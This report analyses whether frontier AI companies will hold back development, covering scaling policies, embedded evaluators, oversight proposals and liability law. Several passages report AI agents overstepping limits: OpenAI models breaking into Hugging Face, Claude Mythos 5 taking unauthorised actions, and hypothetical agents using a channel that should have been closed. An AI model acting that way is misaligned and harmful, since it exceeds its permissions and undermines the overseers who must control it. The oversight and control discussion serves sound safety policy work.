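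The best recent test is evidence against the strongest version of the claim about investors, that they punish any company that slows down. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised a record $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). On 30 November the company announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, as Nolan reports. But this was one morning's trading, and the delay was short. Amodei also announced it in a long essay that contained proposals for regulation, so nobody can tell which part investors liked. They might react very differently to a delay of a year, or to one that lost the company customers.

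Anthropic also has more legal freedom than most companies to put other goals ahead of its shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance those interests against its stated mission of developing AI responsibly. The money from the share sale would cover more than a year of its computing commitments. The company can therefore afford some delay, though its legal form does not stop customers from leaving.

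Critics see a simpler explanation for what the companies say and do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a race for market share and investors' money, and notes that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei called for a slower pace. The analyst Holger Mueller said that a freeze would preserve such a lead, and a rule that applied to every company would do the same. A leader who is frightened and cannot slow down alone would be expected to call for such a rule while continuing to race, but so would one who wants to protect a lead. The two would behave differently only if holding back required a sacrifice that the company's rivals did not also have to make.

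## Have companies kept their promises to hold back?

The leading AI companies have promised in writing to hold back under certain conditions. Anthropic published the first such promise in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. All three have since given themselves more freedom to continue if a rival is less careful.

### How an if-then policy works

In an if-then safety policy, a company names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for them, and promises what it will do if one appears. Usually it promises to add stronger safeguards, and to stop training or withhold the model until they are ready.

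One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help someone with roughly an undergraduate science education make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic must then block dangerous requests with filters called classifiers, keep looking for ways around those filters, and protect the model's weights against theft.

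People who disagree about the danger can support the same policy, because it requires little until a model crosses a threshold. The policy also makes a halt depend on test results. But the company chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results, and it can rewrite the policy.

Anthropic has acted on the safeguards part of its policy. In May 2025 it applied its stricter protections (AI Safety Level 3) to Claude Opus 4 before it had established whether the model crossed the threshold. But eight days earlier, it had narrowed that level's security requirements to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of users bypassing the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. That may be right, but outsiders have reason to be wary when a company relaxes a standard shortly before having to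 meet it.

### How Anthropic's promise to halt changed

In the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included this commitment, as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

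Meanwhile, Anthropic had loosened the rules around it. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. A footnote in the October policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and urged the US government to act. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below.

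The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the general promise to halt. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would be unable to do safety research or benefit the public.

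This is the problem of unilateral restraint from the previous section, though a company that pauses alone still removes some danger if each company's own systems could cause the catastrophe.

Anthropic now promises to delay only "highly capable" models, and only in certain competitive situations. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the rate of AI progress. The last row of the table is inferred from what the other rows leave out.

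| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can show that the risk is contained | To match or exceed the rivals' safety, delaying as needed |
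| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A rival is close behind and cannot show that its system is safe | No delay, although Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause |

People who worry about a race are mostly thinking of the last situation, and it seems the most likely. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that the leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". A company with so small a lead would seldom have clear evidence that nobody else was about to catch up.

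The definition of a highly capable model also matters, because the promised delays apply only once a model meets it. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not meet the test for faster progress if AI was advancing at a steady rate, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and steady progress is a reasonable sign that this has not begun. But the change also means that AI could take over much of the research before the promises apply.

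Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a commitment mainly to disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a report on its models' risks, in which it must admit when a risk is high, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. It also sets public safety goals and grades itself on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company met its goal of building an automated method that finds ways past its biological weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. These reports and goals are useful, but they do not oblige the company to stop.

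People dispute whether Anthropic broke its word. The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it did, and that some of them now consider every laboratory's safety commitments worthless. In the company's defence, it had always described the policy as one it would revise, and it published each change. It also says that when it changed the rule, it did not yet face the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals went ahead. But a promise to halt is useful only if it holds when halting would put the company at a disadvantage. Competition from rivals was foreseeable in 2023, and outsiders can rely little, in a race, on a promise that a company withdraws because of competition.

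### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, including cybersecurity. OpenAI promised to release only models that rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and to stop developing any that still rated critical.

In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework with two capability levels, high and critical. It could release a model with high capability once it judged the safeguards sufficient. For critical capability, it promised to halt development until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

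The new version also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

These conditions make the exception narrower than Anthropic's, because a rival must release something and OpenAI must say publicly that it is responding. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. The last condition is also weaker than it looks, because if the least careful company has almost no safeguards, another can relax its own and still be the safer of the two. A third company can then relax its safeguards in response to the second.

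An early dispute was over the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 *Fortune* reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused the company of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misaligned behaviour that the framework required. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated high for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those protections only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Five months later, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before any of the hacking. These events don't prove that OpenAI broke its framework, but they show the difficulty of letting a company interpret its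 own promise.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was more conditional from the start. In the May 2024 version, the company said it would pause development or release, or take other steps such as more precise tests, if a model reached a warning threshold before protections were ready. In February 2025, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. A revision that September added new dangers to watch for, including harmful manipulation.

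At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all three companies and thirteen others had also promised governments that they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits the companies would set. That promise, which has no penalties attached, made no exception for careless rivals, so the later clauses about competitors are hard to reconcile with it.

### OpenAI's promise of compute

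A promise about resources should be easier to check than a promise to stop. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

OpenAI's promise amounted to less than a fifth of its future compute, because it covered only what the company had already secured, spread over four years. If OpenAI's total compute had doubled every six months, the rate Gan assumes for the industry, the promised amount would have been 2.5% of the total after eighteen months.

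The team apparently did not get even that. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never delivered the promised share. OpenAI did not publish figures that would have confirmed or refuted the report. On this evidence, it probably broke the promise, and no test result or rival's release explained the change. Because OpenAI had set no yearly amounts and appointed nobody to check whether it was keeping the promise, outsiders learned of the shortfall only when people left.

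### Pauses after the incidents of 2026

The companies have sometimes made greater sacrifices to hold back. OpenAI stopped some training after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic soon disclosed its own pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

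Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. The models were being tested without their normal cyber safeguards, so the incidents were not ordinary failures of a released product.

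This is better evidence of willingness to hold back than any policy document, because the company gave up weeks of work. But the pauses came after models had done something wrong, whereas an if-then policy is supposed to take effect before that happens. The pauses were also partial, and Axios wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping".

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Basu, the one-page agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

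Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so a company that fails an audit can legally keep training. It refers only vaguely to possible future laws. Amodei told reporters it was "a start", while David Sacks credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

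### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that its main purposes were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes a statement that the delay could be extended "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic itself will decide whether that progress is satisfactory.

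The company had separately paused the general release of new frontier models, because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable systems. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Nolan reports that it was moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

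Finally, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. It calls this an experiment. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement by delaying each model's use in building the next one. It is a shorter version of the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time these steps would gain. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept throughout the takeoff period, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.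 These figures come from a forecasting model and are very uncertain.

The six-week delay sets the company back by only a few days, largely because its other research continues. When pretraining begins in January, it can use any better methods researchers have found by then, so the model should be more capable than if training had started on time. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it recurs with every new frontier model and delays the research itself.

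Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" for a race this close. He and Lifland could both be right, because a delay can shrink a company's commercial lead without giving the world much more time. The estimate also measures only time. If the reassigned staff make the model safer or harder to steal, the delay will have been worth more than two or three days. Outsiders can judge that better if Anthropic publishes what the staff achieved.

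Critics who want development to stop consider the waits too short. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the 50 to 85 in response to the November essay. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely powerful AI. Six waits of 14 days would total twelve weeks at most.

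It is unclear how far the steps bind Anthropic. On 19 November Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. But Amodei said the company was acting "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as Ortutay reports, and did not present the training delay as a requirement of the policy. On 2 December the newest version on Anthropic's policy page was still July's, so the company had not yet written the November measures into it. Amodei hopes to formalise them over time.

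### Do good examples pull rivals upward?

Amodei defends this approach by arguing that Anthropic's influence on other companies matters more than any single delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how his "race to the top" is supposed to work. Rivals can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Its responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes other companies to adopt similar practices. Its published analyses of risk also help the public oversee the industry.

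His most specific evidence comes from hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates do so, those companies "almost without fail" "become much more interested" in the practice. He names no company or practice, so readers can't check the claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate its importance. The tactic could still work, though perhaps only until rivals noticed.

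OpenAI and Google DeepMind published if-then policies soon after Anthropic did. Anthropic's example was not the only cause, since Britain had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, say that such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The clearest case of a company following Anthropic's example came in September 2026, when Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI within hours.

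Rivals have mostly matched practices that do not slow a company down much, such as publishing a policy or admitting evaluators. Halting could have made a company lose its place at the frontier, and all three companies weakened their promises to halt over the same period. Standards might have fallen further without Anthropic, so this does not refute Amodei, but it suggests that companies are more likely to follow a rival's example when doing so barely slows them down. The November delay will be a harder test because a rival would have to put off one of its own training runs to match it.

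Amodei admits to "a real tension" in Anthropic's strategy. A leading company has more influence over the others, but leading also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The Next Web recounts that in the first half of 2026 the company weakened its safety pledge, withheld its most powerful model from the public, called for a coordinated slowdown, and then released the model.

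The hiring argument also depends on Anthropic's reputation among people who care about safety, and that reputation has suffered. In November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, according to Nolan.

Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should therefore stop trying to be first, since it could set much of the same example from second place. A defender of trying to lead would have to argue that the leader's extra influence outweighs how much it speeds up AI development, and Amodei does not measure either.

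## Who can stop a dangerous decision, and who answers for it?

Each company that has promised to hold back also judges whether it has kept its promise. Several proposals would give that judgement to somebody else, or at least to somebody the public can identify. The fullest is *Who Can Say No?* by Rosenbacke and colleagues, published in October 2026. It asks who controls the speed, without asking any company to slow down. It argues that people mostly lose control of AI by handing over tasks to it one at a time, in organisations where nobody is in a position to refuse.

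### What counts as control

According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, control exists only where someone can notice a serious problem, contest the decision behind it, halt the system and undo what it has done. That person must also stand to lose something by failing to act. By this definition, someone who can only warn, audit or publish does not have control, and neither does an engineer who has a working off switch but no authority to use it. Some decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, cannot be reversed, so control over them has to be exercised beforehand.

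They put three questions to everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI:

1. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for a yes?
2. Which outsiders check the decision, and what power do they have if they object to it?
3. What happens once AI is producing new AI too quickly for people to check?

A press office could answer all three questions in generalities, so each answer must include the name of the person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement takes effect, a number that someone else could measure, and a stopping mechanism that somebody has used or tested in front of independent observers. A company that has never stopped anything may say so. The most informative number, in their view, is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to stop anything.

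### Named owners, supervisors and two clocks

The first of their three measures is to record every consequential decision in writing before anyone acts on it. The record covers who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, whether anyone could still undo the decision, and, later, what happened. A release is the last of many such decisions, so earlier ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to call minor, need records too. The public would see a summary with the decision owner's name. An outside supervisor would keep the evidence and the names of those who objected, so that junior employees could object safely.

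AI agents need an entry as well, because an agent may keep following an instruction after the person who gave it has changed jobs. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date.

The second measure is the supervisor, an independent team inside each frontier company. The team would have the same access as an employee, receive its money from a pooled fund, and have the power to stop any action on a short, published list. The list would include starting a training run above a set amount of compute, releasing a model above a set capability, and letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. The team would take a concern to a named executive, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The chief executive could not dismiss the person who has the power to stop these actions.

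Under the third measure, each company would publish how long every new generation of model took to build, from the start of training until it was ready for release. It would also publish how long an independent team took to check the model, in a review with a scope fixed in advance, and a rule for what reviewers must finish before the next major step.

The two clocks are meant to reveal "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on its next model with serious questions about the last one unresolved. They do not measure safety, since the speed of a review doesn't determine its quality. Suppose one team needs 60 days to review a model. If a new model is ready every 90 days, the team always finishes in time. If AI cuts the interval to 45 days, the team falls another 15 days behind with each model. It finishes reviewing the fourth model 105 days after that model was ready, when the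 company has already built two more. The company could slow down or pay for a second team, and outsiders could see from the published clocks that it had to do one or the other.

The Hugging Face incident is a real example of such a lag. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July.

### From publication to contract to law

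Rosenbacke and colleagues would introduce these measures in three steps. The first is publication, which a company can do on its own. The company names who holds each power, keeps decision records, and publishes its clocks and its rule. This would help rivals little, because it reveals who makes the decisions and not how the models work.

The second step is a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop a dangerous decision. The stops on training and release would take effect only after an agreed number of companies had signed, because a company bound alone would be at a disadvantage. The third step is a law, which is needed because a company that stood to lose years of work could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad.

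A separate body of five to seven named people would publish a judgement of each company's answers. No company or fund being judged would have a seat, and no contributor could supply more than 20% of the body's funding. The body would dissolve after two years if nobody took part.

A company could complete the first step honestly by publishing a chart that shows nobody outside can stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect customers and investors to object, because a hospital or bank can use AI faster when it can defend each decision. That expectation is untested, and they concede that without such pressure the first company to publish would take on the burden and gain nothing. They list fifty older arrangements, from football referees to the two keys that guard nuclear weapons, as illustrations rather than as evidence that the design would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that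 they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if companies adopt the measures.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are the closest existing equivalent to the proposed supervisor. Outsiders used to test models mostly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

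Anthropic began first. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that the team's six members have almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)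 notes that Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions, including that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it might speed up other developers. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason is a serious one in a race, but the public and Parliament have to take METR's word for the result, although that is better than having only Anthropic's.

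METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reviewing a previous risk report in May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Evaluators can therefore influence what a company says about its models, but neither review gave METR any power over the models.

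OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and describes work by four organisations. A team of six from Apollo Research has four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire is analysing what happens inside the models, and Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's own alignment tests.

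Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of its access, which it says is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the most serious restriction because an unreleased model was involved in the Hugging Face incident. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

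*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish.

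Altman had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it does not fulfil that promise, and researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agree. Transluce and OpenAI plan to arrange broader access in early 2027.

### Are they like bank supervisors?

Amodei cites the precedent of bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that his plan omits three things that make bank supervision work. A bank cannot cut off its supervisor's pay. The supervisor has a known series of responses, from a question to a warning to an order. The supervisor can also act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

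| | Bank supervisor | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | What the law entitles it to demand | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, tests and records |
| Payment | From the state or a compulsory levy | None for the first assessment, apart from free use of models | None, apart from computing, devices and workspace |
| What it can publish | Usually little about an individual bank | Its conclusions, after redactions | Findings on released models, after redactions |
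| Power to stop | Can restrict a bank's business or withdraw its licence | None announced | None announced |

The evaluators have one advantage, since they can tell the public much more than a bank supervisor usually can. But formal powers help only if someone uses them. FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

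American bank supervision began by agreement. When the country had no central bank, New York's clearing house inspected its member banks and suspended or expelled any that failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues model their contract on this arrangement. Expulsion hurt a bank because it needed the clearing house to do business. AI companies do not depend on a comparable body, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want cloud providers, insurers and customers to require an AI company to accept supervision before they deal with it.

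A supervisor would also need to know when to order a stop. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and companies seldom make safety claims precise enough to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would partly address this by having developers make specific claims that evaluators try to verify or refute.

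### Employees who speak up

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to end such agreements, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

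Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but a company can take a grave risk without breaking any law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI addresses part of this gap. It bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The largest developers must also give employees a way to report such dangers anonymously within the company.

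This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, and it does not cover public statements. Coxon trained models and announced his concerns online, so both limits would probably have excluded him.

### Boards, trusts and public benefit corporations

A company's board can overrule its chief executive or dismiss him. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him but could not make the decision last without the support of staff and investors.

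Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a stronger role for the committee, which can now halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, so it comes closer to having real power to stop a release than any embedded evaluator does. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, sees early signs that the nonprofit is not exercising enough oversight. Rosenbacke and colleagues' standard would require OpenAI to show that the committee has used or tested its power.

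Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company. Under the design Anthropic announced in 2023, the trustees choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. They cannot stop a release themselves, so they would need to choose directors willing to stop it. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

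Both companies are public benefit corporations, a legal form that protects directors who hold back a lucrative model but does little to force reluctant directors to hold one back. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how the directors balanced profit against the company's mission, so people whom a model might harm cannot. In a listed company, shareholders need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue.

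### One release decision, step by step

Suppose a company has adopted all three measures and plans to release a model on 1 June. On 4 May an engineer notices that agents in a test have been exchanging messages through a channel that should have been closed. She enters this in the decision record, where the supervisor can read it.

A reviewer whose pay does not depend on the release writes a challenge. He accepts that the messages look harmless, but points out that nobody knows how the agents found the channel or whether they had used it in earlier tests. He asks for three weeks to search the logs.

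The head of product owns the decision and must answer him in writing before making it. She could postpone the release, limit it to a few customers, or go ahead. On 12 May she decides to go ahead, because customers will run the model on systems that lack this channel.

The supervisor is not satisfied, since agents that found one unexpected channel may find another. She takes her concern to the chief executive, who has two days to respond, and then to the board, which has five. Both back the head of product. On 20 May the supervisor halts the release for two weeks. The company appeals, but the independent body extends the halt because the company's published rule requires a review of every serious incident before a release.

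The search finds the same behaviour in three earlier tests and traces it to a flaw in training. The company fixes the flaw and releases the model on 22 June, three weeks late. The public summary names the head of product and records that she overrode a challenge before the supervisor stopped the release. If the search had found nothing, customers would have waited three weeks for no benefit, though the stop might still have been reasonable given the evidence available in May.

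If the model later causes serious harm, a public review follows. The reviewers ask whether the company disclosed the evidence, stated its uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and avoided retaliating against the critic. A decision owner who did these things has a defence despite the harm.

Under today's arrangements, no outsider could have halted the release. At OpenAI, the board's committee could have stopped it if it had known and chosen to act. At Anthropic, METR could have published its disagreement, but perhaps too late to matter. METR's doubts about the models of 15 July became public on 5 November, sixteen weeks later.

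### Paperwork, scapegoats and divided loyalties

People who must complete a record for every major decision may learn to do it without thinking, or add a challenge afterwards to make the file look complete. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the supervisor keep the timestamps, audit a sample of decisions and count how many changed after a challenge. A company could still inflate that count with trivial objections. Requiring records for only a short list of decisions would make the process less likely to become routine, but might miss the early choices that make a release almost inevitable.

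A named person can also become a scapegoat for a whole company's failure. The proposal would therefore require the owner to be senior and would keep a record of everyone who supplied evidence or objected. It also includes a warning against too much personal exposure, because a surgeon judged on death rates can lower them by refusing the sickest patients. An executive in a similar position might choose whatever was easiest to defend. Judging the process rather than the outcome makes this less likely, but it gives people another reason to perfect their paperwork.

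The objection about loyalty is harder to answer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its authority, and the two organisations are too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

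METR's public disagreement about the July models is some evidence of independence, but METR agreed with Anthropic on the more important question of whether the risk was low. Goodfire's position is more awkward because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, an approach that Goodfire turned down.

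Pooled funding, fixed terms and a waiting period before a supervisor may join the company would reduce the temptation to please the company, but they would not remove the social ties between supervisors and the company. Many people who can judge a frontier model have worked for a frontier company or will later, and a rule that excluded them all might leave too few qualified supervisors.

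## Could the law make developers pay for harm or prove safety first?

An AI company cannot opt out of the law the way it can leave a voluntary agreement or end an evaluator's access. Legislatures and courts can make a developer pay for the harm its systems cause, which leaves the company to decide how much risk to run. They can also require it to show that a system is safe before training, using or releasing it, which gives someone outside the company a say in that decision. Either kind of law can be made stricter as a developer's systems become more capable.

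### Negligence, strict liability and shared liability

The ordinary rule in American law is negligence, which requires an injured person to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, illustrates strict liability with a person hit by rubble from nearby blasting or bitten by a neighbour's pet tiger. American courts apply this rule to uncommon activities that remain very dangerous even when people take care.

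Under joint and several liability, an injured person can collect the whole sum from any one of the parties responsible for the harm, and whoever pays can then claim shares from the others. Suppose a developer, a cloud provider and a business customer are all liable for a $10 billion loss, and the customer goes bankrupt. The other two must cover its share, so each has a reason to check its partners' safety practices before working with them.

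Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts or legislatures to apply strict liability to advanced AI. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he argues that a victim suing for negligence must name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that not building the system does not count. The victim may therefore lose if nobody knows how to prevent a model's dangerous behaviour.

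Ramakrishnan disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a company can be negligent simply by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and a British judge's remark in 1951 that people should not play cricket on a ground where the game creates a substantial risk. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's behaviour was impossible to prevent, and he doubts that a jury would accept that defence.

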